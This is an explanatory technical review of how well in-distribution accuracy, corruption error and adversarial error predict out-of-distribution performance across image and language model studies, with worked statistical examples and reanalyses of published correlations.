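Suppose $\alpha/\gamma = 0.6$, for example because the signal shrinks to 60% of its strength while the noise stays the same. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.77, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 78%. Other values follow in the same way:

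| ID accuracy | Probit | 0.6 × probit | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 56% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.77 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.99 | 84% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.40 | 92% |

A four-point gain in ID accuracy, from 95% to 99%, comes with an eight-point gain in OOD accuracy. Small differences near the top of an ID leaderboard can therefore matter a good deal after a shift, if the test set is large enough to measure them.

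The bound is tighter when $d$ is larger. For $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it places the OOD accuracy of the classifier with 90% ID accuracy within about 0.3 points of 78% if there are 100,000 coordinates, but only between 69% and 85% if there are 100. With 100 coordinates, two classifiers with the same ID accuracy could therefore differ widely in OOD accuracy.

Real images satisfy none of these assumptions exactly, and the theorem covers only linear classifiers. In simulations, nearest-neighbour models and random forests followed the same line, but that doesn't explain why deep networks do so on photographs. The theorem also predicts a line through 50% on both axes, whereas the conjecture about real datasets allows an offset as well as a slope.

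The setting is more useful for showing when the line can fail. If someone chooses $\Delta$ to lower a particular classifier's accuracy, the second term is no longer small. Pretraining data that contain information about $\Delta$ can lift a model above the line. The line also fails when the original noise is stronger in some directions than others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them. A classifier that relies on directions with little original noise then loses more accuracy than one that doesn't, even if their ID accuracies are equal.

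Miller and colleagues checked this last prediction on CIFAR-10. When they added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel, $R^2$ was only 0.44. When they added noise with the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This supports the explanation for one synthetic shift, but a team can't use it to predict whether data from a new hospital or camera will produce a line.

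### The 2022 comparison

Wenzel and colleagues tested the idea on a wider range of natural shifts and compared accuracy with other metrics on the same models. Their ten tasks were:

| Task | Images | What differs between datasets | Dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | objects and animals | photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch | 12 |
| VLCS | objects in photographs | which of four photo collections | 12 |
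| DomainNet | objects | six styles, including quick drawings | 30 |
| Office-Home | household and office objects | art, clip art, product pictures or photographs | 12 |
| SVIRO | simulated car interiors | vehicle | 90 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife photographs | camera location | 12 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue slides | hospital | 1 |
| FMoW | satellite images | time and region | 1 |
| iWildCam | wildlife photographs | camera | 1 |
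| RxRx1 | cells under a microscope | experiment | 1 |

Wenzel and colleagues drew the 172 dataset pairs from the 36 datasets in these tasks. The nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, include convolutional networks, transformers and networks built from simpler mixing layers. The team fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using about 17 years of computing time on one type of graphics processor.

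For each architecture, they varied the learning rate, the length of training and the use of random image alterations during training. They fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer, and trained on the full dataset, 100 images per class or 10 images per class. The networks therefore differ in quality for many reasons besides their architecture.

The six metrics were classification error, NLL, ECE, adversarial error at two attack strengths, and demographic disparity, a measure of invariance. The team also measured most of them on corrupted ID images, then computed each metric's raw predictiveness, averaged over the tasks as described above.

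Of the metrics Wenzel and colleagues compared, ID error best predicted OOD error. The study's appendix gives corruption error an average rank correlation of 0.44 and puts ID error 0.05 higher, at about 0.49. Adversarial error and NLL also scored lower than ID error, and ECE did not predict OOD error. Within individual tasks, classification error was again the strongest predictor among the ID metrics. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that people who want lower error on shifted data should first try to lower ID error.

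### How much help is a correlation of 0.49?

If the rank correlation on a dataset pair is 0.49, and ID and OOD error follow a joint normal distribution, then the model with lower ID error in a random pair of models will also have lower OOD error about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a team chooses the best of nine models by ID error, that model will on average rank about third in OOD error, while a random choice would rank fifth. Choosing by accuracy is clearly better than guessing, but the team should expect to miss the best model often.

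The average also hides large differences between tasks. The error rates that Wenzel and colleagues list for nine architectures give a rank correlation between average ID error and OOD error of 0.97 on Office-Home but only 0.33 on PACS, though both tasks involve changes of visual style. With only nine architectures, chance could easily shift either number, but ID error would clearly have helped a team working with PACS sketches less than one working with Office-Home clip art.

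Averaged over all ten tasks, the architectures' ID and OOD errors have a rank correlation of 0.99. DeiT comes first on both, followed by Swin, another transformer, while DenseNet comes last on both. The average of 0.49, by contrast, describes how well ID error ranks individual fine-tuned networks on a particular shift, where the peculiarities of that shift don't average out. ID error therefore seems to predict which architectures do well in general better than it predicts which network will do best on one new dataset.

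Weighting the tasks equally also affects the 0.49. RxRx1 counts for a tenth of the result, although every architecture misclassified at least 87% of its images on average, even on ID data, and few people would use networks that inaccurate.

The gap between this result and the near-perfect lines of 2021 has at least two causes. Miller and colleagues included weak methods and networks trained on very little data, so ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely. Most of Wenzel and colleagues' fine-tuned networks started from strong pretrained weights, and on some tasks there was little variation in ID accuracy to rank them by. On SVIRO, for instance, the architectures' average ID errors ranged only from 1.4% to 4.7%. The shifts also differed in size, since repeating the CIFAR-10 collection procedure changes the images far less than moving from photographs to quick drawings.

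The two studies largely agree on the three datasets they share. Both found a clear relation between ID and OOD accuracy on FMoW and iWildCam, and neither found one on Camelyon17. The later study therefore doesn't refute the earlier fits, but it shows that they are a poor guide to what to expect on an arbitrary shift.

### What the metrics have in common

Wenzel and colleagues also used factor analysis to see which metrics carry the same information. This technique tries to explain many measured quantities by a few hidden ones, which it calls factors. They made a table with one row per fine-tuned network and 16 columns. The columns held the six metrics on ID data, four of them on corrupted data, and all six averaged over the OOD datasets. After standardising each column, the method approximates column $c_i$ as

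$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1}f_1 + \lambda_{i2}f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik}f_k.$$

The $f$s are the factors, and the loading $\lambda_{ij}$ is how strongly metric $i$ depends on factor $j$. In this analysis the factors are uncorrelated, so the correlation between two metrics is roughly the sum of the products of their loadings. Suppose ID error had a loading of 0.9 on the first factor and none on the second, while OOD error had loadings of 0.6 and 0.7. The correlation between them would be about $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. A measurement that depends only on the first factor could not predict the part of OOD error that comes from the second.

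Wenzel and colleagues kept four factors, following a common rule that drops any factor that explains less variation than a single metric does. Each was easy to interpret:

- The first covered classification error, NLL and adversarial error, along with error and NLL on corrupted images.
- The second appeared in almost every OOD metric and in no ID or corrupted metric.
- The third mainly covered ECE.
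- The fourth mainly covered demographic disparity.

ID error predicts OOD error to some extent because both depended on the first factor. The second factor matters more for anyone hoping to find a better ID metric, because it helped determine OOD error but was barely reflected in any of the ID measurements, including those taken under attack or corruption.

However, the analysis pools networks from all datasets, which risks the misleading correlations described above. A network fine-tuned on RxRx1 has high error on clean, corrupted, attacked and OOD images, while one fine-tuned on SVIRO has low error on most of these. This difference alone pushes the error metrics towards a common factor. The factors therefore summarize the data usefully, but the correlations within dataset pairs are better evidence for choosing a model.

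### Demographic disparity

The fourth factor comes from research on invariance, the idea that a model should rely on features whose relation to the class stays the same everywhere. A cow's shape identifies it in a field or on a beach, but grass in the background helps only in the field. Researchers can check whether a model behaves the same way across data from several sources, but a single ID dataset gives them no such groups to compare.

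Wenzel and colleagues therefore used an existing method that divides the ID images into two groups by searching for the division that maximises a penalty from invariant risk minimisation, a method for training a classifier to be optimal in every group at once. A high penalty means the classifier is far from this goal. They then computed demographic disparity, which measures how much the model's predictions differ between the two groups. A model that predicts "dog" for 30% of images in one group and 50% in the other has a larger disparity than one that predicts "dog" equally often in both. The name comes from work on fairness, but the groups here need not correspond to people or to anything else recognisable.

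Demographic disparity did not predict OOD error overall. On Terra Incognita, models with low disparity tended to make fewer OOD mistakes, while on FMoW they tended to make more. Disparity did seem to be a good proxy for calibration on OOD data. It may have failed to predict error because predictions can differ between groups without being wrong. If one group contains more dogs, even a perfect classifier will predict "dog" more often there. The result is therefore evidence against this measure, but not against the idea that invariant features help.

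### Limits of the 2022 result

Wenzel and colleagues averaged over many configurations, often more than 100, instead of repeating fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, which would have taken too much compute. This makes the overall correlations more stable, but it can't show how much OOD error would vary if one configuration were run again. Where that variation is large, some of the unexplained difference between networks may be due to chance, which no metric could predict. Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten runs on Camelyon17, and OOD accuracy still varied widely between models.

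The architectures also differed in pretraining. Each set of public weights was trained with its own optimiser, learning rates and image alterations, and ViT-B was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet than most of the others. Wenzel and colleagues warn that these differences confound comparisons between architectures. The differences can also distort the metrics' scores, as described above.

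Finally, the comparison is from 2022, and every network in it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. It doesn't include large vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, or the generative models that now answer questions about pictures.

### Newer image models

*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under shifts of gradually increasing strength, again found that ID and OOD accuracy were correlated. It also tested whether larger models have an advantage beyond their higher ID accuracy. In the DeiT3 family of transformers, larger models did better on shifted images, but their higher ID accuracy accounted for the whole gain. The partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy, was −0.358. This supports using ID accuracy as a predictor within one family of similar models.

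Comparisons between model families are harder. Hesse and colleagues evaluated 326 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets, including sketches and silhouettes. Vision-language models kept a large share of their accuracy. When only the last layer was trained on ImageNet after self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, networks generally did worse than ordinary supervised ones but kept a larger share of their accuracy on OOD data. These results show that training methods change the size of the drop, but not how often choosing by ID accuracy would lead to the wrong model.

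*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) challenges plain accuracy more directly, using 36 image models and 39 vision-language models. It measures the severity of ImageNet mistakes by the distance between the predicted and correct classes in a class hierarchy, so confusing two breeds of dog counts less than confusing a dog with a bus. Across all 75 models, this distance predicted performance on four severely shifted datasets better than ImageNet accuracy did. ImageNet accuracy was the better predictor for ImageNet-V2, the mildest shift.

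However, ImageNet is not really ID data for vision-language models, whose training images came from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues found, in models trained on captioned photographs, that such differences in training data can change the OOD accuracy associated with a given ImageNet accuracy. The result is therefore a reason not to use ImageNet accuracy to compare models with different training data, but it is weaker evidence against accuracy measured on data from a model's own training distribution.

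### Models that answer questions about images

Generative vision-language models answer questions in words, and researchers often choose between them by their scores on public benchmarks. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) studied yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Some questions are misleading because the scene suggests the wrong answer. For example, a desk with a keyboard and a screen may lead a model to report a mouse that isn't there.

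One study ranked 18 models by their error on questions about random objects, and again by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The rank correlation was −0.15. With only 18 models, this is compatible with no relation or a moderate positive one, but not with the strong relation needed to predict the second ranking from the first. The second ranking also counts only false reports of absent objects, so a model that says "no" too often would do well on it and still miss objects that are present.

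Such reversals happen when misleading questions raise one model's error much more than another's. In an invented example, model K's error rises from 5% on ordinary questions to 35% on misleading ones, while model L's rises from 10% to only 15%.

| Share of misleading questions | Error of K | Error of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 8% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 80% | 29% | 14% |

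Choosing the model with the lowest source error, the error on the familiar questions, always selects K. K is the right choice as long as fewer than 20% of the new questions are misleading. Mohammad and Younis estimate each model's extra error on misleading questions by erasing an object from each of 100 labelled images and asking the model whether the object is there. From the error rate on these questions, they subtract the error rate on questions about an unrelated absent object in the same edited images. To predict the model's error on the new data, they multiply the difference by the estimated share of misleading questions and add the source error.

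In preregistered tests on new images where most questions were misleading, choosing a model by source error gave an error of 30.4% on two image collections, while choosing by the paper's score gave 18.8%. On a third collection, COCO, the score did not lower the error, contrary to prediction. The score also requires some knowledge of the target, including 650 to 1,200 labelled target items to calibrate the detector of misleading questions, so it cannot replace ID accuracy when a team has no target data. But the experiment shows that ID accuracy can be a poor guide when the new data contain many more cases of a kind that is rare in the old data.

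*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026), a much smaller study of models that reason over videos, scores how well the video supports a model's reasoning steps. The score correlated at 0.83 with the share of accuracy that models kept on OOD data, with a partial correlation of 0.68 after controlling for accuracy. But the 24 data points come from eight models on three benchmarks, so they are not independent. The reported 95% interval, 0.76 to 0.91, is even narrower than the 0.64 to 0.92 that the standard formula gives for 24 independent points. The correlations are also with the share of accuracy kept, not with OOD accuracy itself. The finding justifies testing the score on more models, but it doesn't establish that the score is a better predictor than accuracy.

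### Text and language models

The clearest evidence on text comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on small samples from standard datasets, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task.

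They did not report how well ID accuracy ranks the seven models, but one can calculate it from their accuracies. For models fine-tuned on 128 examples from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the rank correlations between ID and OOD accuracy are:

| OOD dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.93 |
| RTE | 0.86 |
| SciTail | 0.54 |
| ANLI | 0.31 |
| HANS | 0.29 |
| WNLI | −0.04 |
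| PAWS | −0.11 |

The mean is 0.40, not far from the 0.49 for images, and the spread is similarly wide. These numbers are rough, because with only seven models an unrelated metric would often reach 0.4 or −0.4 by chance. On WNLI and PAWS, all four OPT models scored within about two points of random guessing (50%), so their order on those datasets means little. Still, testing on only one OOD dataset could have made ID accuracy look like either an excellent predictor or a worthless one.

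Boglioni and colleagues measured each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicted its accuracy on each OOD dataset from its ID accuracy. They then checked whether the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted OOD accuracy, were correlated across datasets. If models had a general ability to handle unfamiliar text beyond their ID accuracy, these correlations should usually have been positive. Instead, the residuals on two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, with no clear effect of model size or training dataset. The residuals therefore gave no evidence of a single underlying quality that a better ID metric could measure. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and all the experiments used one task.

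For language models that predict text instead of choosing a class, researchers usually measure loss, the NLL of the next word or word fragment. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared ID loss with several geometric properties of a model's internal representations. One property had a rank correlation of 0.83 with loss on computer code, the OOD data. Adjustment with a linear regression reduced the correlation to 0.002, but another form of regression reduced it only to 0.80, so how much the geometry added depended heavily on the method of adjustment. The study concluded that ID loss predicted OOD performance better than the geometric measures did. This resembles the finding for image classifiers, although it concerns loss and not the share of wrong answers.

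## Does error on corrupted images add information?

On average, corruption error adds little or nothing to ID error as a predictor of OOD error. In the 172-pair comparison by Wenzel and colleagues, corruption error predicted OOD error slightly less well than ID error did, and its score after adjustment for ID error was 0.01. That score is less certain than it looks. Corruption tests seem to predict OOD error better when the real shift resembles the corruptions, as with snow in street scenes.

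### How researchers build the benchmarks

ImageNet-C, the usual model for such tests, has 15 corruption types in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type of corruption comes at five severities, and Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within a severity where they could. For example, every foggy image has its own fog pattern.

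The choice of corruptions and severities affects which models look best. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) pointed out that *ImageNet-C* has no occlusion, translation or rotation. *CNS-Bench* tested models at seven levels of contrast and found that their ranking changed with the level. Averaging over levels hides these changes. Suppose one model's error rises evenly from 20% at the mildest severity to 60% at the harshest, while another's rises evenly from 28% to 48%. The second has the lower average, 38% against 40%, but the first is the better choice if the real shift is mild.

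Hendrycks and Dietterich already suspected that corruption error mostly followed clean error. They therefore also measured how much accuracy a network loses under corruption, relative to AlexNet's loss. For corruption type $c$,

$$\mathrm{RelCE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

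The table gives averages over the 15 types, with AlexNet set to 100.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes on corrupted images than AlexNet, but it lost slightly more accuracy under corruption. Its advantage came from its higher accuracy on clean images. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower corruption error, so the two metrics can rank models differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that corruption robustness might be a better way to measure future progress than clean error. It would be a better predictor of OOD error only if these differences in ranking carried over to natural shifts.

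### The 172-pair result

Wenzel and colleagues applied 17 corruption types at five severities to every task's ID test set, producing 85 altered copies of each image. Some combinations, such as weather effects on microscope images, have no obvious real counterpart.

| Measurements compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ID error and OOD error | about 0.49 |
| Corruption error and OOD error | 0.44 |
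| ID error and corruption error | 0.68 |
| Corruption error and the OOD error that ID error leaves unexplained | 0.01 |

Corruption error has a correlation of 0.68 with ID error, so the two overlap only partly. A metric with this much overlap could still reach an adjusted score of about 0.73, so the overlap alone doesn't explain corruption error's score of 0.01. Networks with similar ID error differed in corruption error, but on average those differences had almost no relation to how well the networks did on new data.

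NLL on corrupted images followed the same pattern: its raw correlation was clear but shrank after adjustment. Corrupted images were more useful for predicting calibration, since ECE on them predicted ECE on OOD data better than ECE on clean ID images did. Corruption error also correlated strongly with adversarial error, so a team that expects artificial corruptions could learn something from adversarial tests. For natural shifts, Wenzel and colleagues advise against substituting corruptions for real held-out OOD data.

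### How firm is the 0.01?

The other three correlations in the table offer a rough check. Putting them into the partial correlation formula gives

$$\frac{0.44 - 0.68\times 0.49}{\sqrt{(1-0.68^2)(1-0.49^2)}} \approx 0.17.$$

Removing the influence of ID error from OOD error only, as Wenzel and colleagues did, gives about 0.12. Both values are well above 0.01, but this doesn't show that the published score is wrong.

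One reason for the difference is that the inputs are averages over many dataset pairs, but the formula holds only within a single pair. In the invented example below, half of the pairs have the correlations in the first row and the other half have those in the second.

| | ID and OOD error | ID and corruption error | Corruption and OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
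| Second half | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

In each half, the last correlation is the product of the other two, up to rounding, so corruption error adds nothing on any pair. But the averages match the published ones, and putting them into the formula still gives 0.17. This happens whenever ID error predicts corruption error and OOD error both well on some pairs and both poorly on others. That is plausible here because on a task like SVIRO, where most networks have nearly the same ID error, ID error can't rank them well on anything.

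The other reason is that the adjustment fits a straight line to the error rates and then ranks the residuals, so a few extreme networks can change the line's slope. Suppose four networks have ID errors of 4, 5, 6 and 7% and OOD errors of 30, 33, 36 and 39%, while a fifth failed to train and has 90% error on both. A metric that only reproduces the ranking by ID error then gets an adjusted score of 0.7. If the first four OOD errors were 40, 40.2, 40.4 and 40.6% instead, the same metric would get −0.7. Some networks in the 172-pair comparison did fail to converge, so its adjusted scores could be too high or too low.

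Chance also affects the average because it covers only ten tasks, all weighted equally. If adjusted scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, the average would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a true value of 0.1 could plausibly produce a result of 0.01.

The evidence therefore better supports the claim that corruption error adds little information on average than the claim that it adds none. The difference matters little to a team choosing a network. Even if the partial correlation were 0.17, the best weighted combination of ID error and corruption error would have a correlation of about 0.51 with OOD error, compared with 0.49 for ID error alone. Measuring corruption error would take 85 extra forward passes per test image.

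### From artificial images to real ones

Wenzel and colleagues labelled each dataset as artificial (sketches, clip art, simulated scenes) or real. Corruption metrics predicted OOD error better for models trained on artificial images and tested on real ones than for the reverse.

A possible explanation is that photographs contain noise, blur and uneven lighting that clean drawings lack. Training on clip art doesn't expose a network to these disturbances, and corruptions imitate some of them. Going from photographs to sketches mostly removes colour and texture, which none of the standard corruptions does. Error on corrupted images would therefore be less informative for the team that has photographs but no sketches.

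This finding rests on only 24 of the 172 pairs, 12 from artificial to real images and 12 the other way, all from PACS, DomainNet and Office-Home. The comparison also uses raw correlations, which don't control for ID error. ID error may have been a better predictor in the favourable direction too, so corruption error may not have added any information.

### The 2020 study of ImageNet models

Two years earlier, Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including many designed or trained to be robust, in 213 test conditions. They calculated each model's effective robustness on corrupted images and on natural OOD data, then correlated the two across the non-standard models. This removes the effect of ID accuracy from both measures, as partial correlation does.

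The next table gives the ordinary correlations for the average over all corruptions and for the best single corruption type. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames. In the "nearby frames" versions, a model fails if it misclassifies a frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbours.

| Natural shift | Average over corruptions | Best single corruption |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.25 | 0.56 (brightness) |
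| ObjectNet | 0.06 | 0.48 (brightness) |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.16 (brightness) |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.67 (Gaussian blur) |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.57 (Gaussian blur) |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, nearby frames | 0.65 | 0.80 (JPEG compression, spatter) |
| YTBB-Robust, nearby frames | 0.52 | 0.66 (speckle noise, spatter) |

For the three collections of still photographs, average robustness to corruptions added almost nothing to the predictions from ID accuracy. This agrees with the 172-pair result, although the models, datasets and methods differ. The correlations for video were much higher, perhaps because video frames often contain motion blur and compression artefacts.

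The last column overstates what a team could achieve, because it reports the best of many corruptions, chosen after the results were known. Which corruptions predict best also depends on small technical choices. Brightness had a correlation of 0.48 with ObjectNet when Taori and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, but only 0.11 when they applied the change in memory. The published files are JPEGs, so every corruption in them also includes some compression.

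For the nearby-frames tests, robustness to fog and to contrast changes had negative correlations, between −0.50 and −0.64. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks probably explain much of this, because they did well on nearby frames relative to their ID accuracy but poorly under contrast changes. A single group of unusual models can produce a strong correlation, and this group may also have raised some of the positive correlations in the table.

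### When the shift resembles the corruptions

Error on corrupted images is most likely to add information when the real shift is close to one that a program can imitate. If a factory replaces a camera with a noisier one and changes nothing else, adding the right amount of noise to the old test images gives nearly the same data as the new camera. Error on those images then measures almost directly the error to expect after the change. Accuracy on clean images can be a weak predictor in such cases, as it was when Miller and colleagues added independent noise to CIFAR-10 images.

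*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, real weather. It studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The researchers tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They used Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored each model by how well its predicted regions overlapped with the true ones.

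| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

The worst score across the 15 corruptions predicted performance on ACDC slightly better than the average did. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition.

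The correlation of 0.759 is much higher than the 0.44 for natural shifts in general, but it doesn't control for performance on clean images. If performance on clean Cityscapes images had a correlation of 0.87 with both the corrupted and the real-weather scores, it would account for the whole 0.759. The study therefore shows that corruption tests can predict how models rank in bad weather, but not that they do so better than a test on clean images.

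The results for individual conditions also show that the right corruption is hard to pick in advance. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow had the highest correlation of all, even though it looks quite different from real snow to a person. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others. A corruption's name or appearance is a poor guide to how well it will predict performance, but a team with a few labelled images from the new conditions could use them to check its selection.

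### Training on similar corruptions

Corruption error is harder to interpret if some of the models were trained on images similar to the corrupted ones. Many training methods randomly alter images to make a network more robust. AugMix, for instance, blends several altered copies of each training image, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a modified neural network. Such methods can greatly reduce corruption error without reducing error on natural shifts as much.

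Taori and colleagues' results for versions of ResNet-50 show the problem. The last column is effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, in points of accuracy.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.36 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
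| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 |

The special training raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 9 to 16 points but changed effective robustness by at most about one point. A team choosing by corruption error would prefer the network in the last row to the standard one. But that network was 3.4 points less accurate on ImageNet, and its small gain in effective robustness did not make up for this, so it was also less accurate on ImageNet-V2.

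Training a network on corrupted images often makes it robust only to the corruptions it was trained on. Taori and colleagues trained several ResNet-50s on single corruptions or small sets of them and found that the benefit mostly didn't carry over to other corruptions. Low error on noisy images therefore doesn't show whether a network handles unfamiliar input well or was just trained on a lot of noise.

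Training on altered images can still be worthwhile. On YTBB-Robust single frames, a ResNet-50 was 6.3 points more accurate than the ordinary version when trained on JPEG compression and 4.0 points more accurate when trained on Gaussian noise. DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Wenzel and colleagues found that AugMix and a similar method, RandAugment, generally improved accuracy on OOD data, especially when networks had few training images. But the size of the benefit depends on the shift and can't be inferred from the drop in corruption error.

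Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 benchmark corruptions and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for tuning models. A team that trains on corrupted images can likewise keep some types out of training for the final comparison. The reserved types should differ in kind from those used in training, since a network trained on Gaussian noise has an advantage on speckle noise.

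## Does error under adversarial attack add information?

Adversarial error seems to add almost nothing to ID error as a predictor of error on natural OOD data. In the 172-pair comparison, it predicted OOD error less well than ID error did, and Wenzel and colleagues found little or no extra information in it after adjusting for ID error. Their attacks were probably very weak, so stronger ones might still help. But a later study of 326 ImageNet models used much stronger attacks and found almost no correlation between robustness to them and OOD robustness. Adversarial tests are more useful for predicting error under attack on new data.

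### What the theory covers

For a shift of distance $r$, the theorem by Yi and colleagues requires a model whose loss stays stable under image changes of up to $2r$. Natural shifts are usually too large for any model to meet this condition.

Many image classifiers take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The L2 norm of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in these numbers. Suppose a new camera makes every colour value brighter by 10 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and otherwise takes the same pictures. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the norm of this change is

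$$\frac{10}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 15.2.$$

The old and new distributions are then 15.2 apart. To apply the theorem, a team would need a model whose loss stays stable under every change with a norm of up to 30.4. By comparison, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests ImageNet models against L2 attacks with a norm of 1. Many networks would perform well on slightly brighter pictures, but the theorem can't show this because it depends on the worst change of a given size.

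The theorem also limits only the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A model can have a smaller gap than another model and still do worse on both, as model H does above. So even where the theorem applies, robustness to small changes can't rank models by itself.

Yi and colleagues extend the argument to pretraining. They show in theory that a pretrained model generalizes better to OOD data after fine-tuning if it starts out more robust to small input changes. To test this, they pretrained a network on attacked ImageNet images and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They also found that ordinary pretraining makes language models more robust to changed inputs, and that more examples and more training steps increase this robustness. But more data and longer training usually improve accuracy too, so one has to adjust for accuracy to see whether robustness contributes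 separately.

### The 172-pair result

Wenzel and colleagues attacked every ID test image with APGD at two L2 sizes, 0.001 and 0.02, and averaged the two error rates. Networks with lower adversarial error tended to have lower OOD error, but ID error fully explained the relation. They concluded that adversarial changes are a poor model of natural shifts.

Adversarial error closely tracked corruption error, partly because both reflect error on unaltered images. Training can also affect both metrics at once. For instance, RandAugment and AugMix generally improved accuracy on both attacked and corrupted images.

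Adversarial error on ID data also predicted adversarial error on OOD data well. When Wenzel and colleagues correlated each metric on ID data with the same metric on OOD data, adversarial error had the highest correlation and ECE the lowest. A team that expects someone to tamper with its sketches can therefore learn something from attacks on photographs, but those attacks won't help it predict errors on ordinary sketches.

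### How strong were the attacks?

The definition of adversarial error shows why the size of the attack matters. For an attack of size $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathrm{AdvErr}(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{Err} + \mathrm{Flip}(\varepsilon),$$

where $\mathrm{Flip}(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that some change of size $\varepsilon$ or less would make it misclassify. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, few images flip and adversarial error is nearly the same as ID error. Such a metric could hardly add information.

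The table compares the attacks with those in two other studies, for an image of 224 × 224 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1. The last column gives the change in each colour value if the attack spreads its changes evenly.

| Attack | L2 norm | Change per colour value, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues, smaller | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Wenzel and colleagues, larger | 0.02 | 0.013 |
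| Li and colleagues, L2 attack on ImageNet | 1 | 0.66 |
| Hesse and colleagues, single-step attack | 12.2 | 8 |

Both attacks, with norms of 0.001 and 0.02, change the image extremely little. An ordinary image file can't store the smaller change, because altering one colour value by a single level gives a norm of 0.0039. A change with norm 0.02 could alter at most 26 of the 150,528 values by one level each.

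This interpretation of the design depends on the range of the pixel values, which Wenzel and colleagues don't state. If the values ran from 0 to 255, the attacks were even weaker. If "size" meant the typical change per colour value instead of the norm of the whole change, the larger attack would have a norm of about 7.8, which is strong.

The study's results also imply that adversarial error ranked the networks differently from ID error on at least some dataset pairs. If the attacks had hardly changed any predictions, adversarial error would have predicted OOD error about as well as ID error did, and its ID and OOD values would have correlated about as strongly as those of classification error. Instead, it predicted OOD error less well, and its ID and OOD values correlated more strongly.

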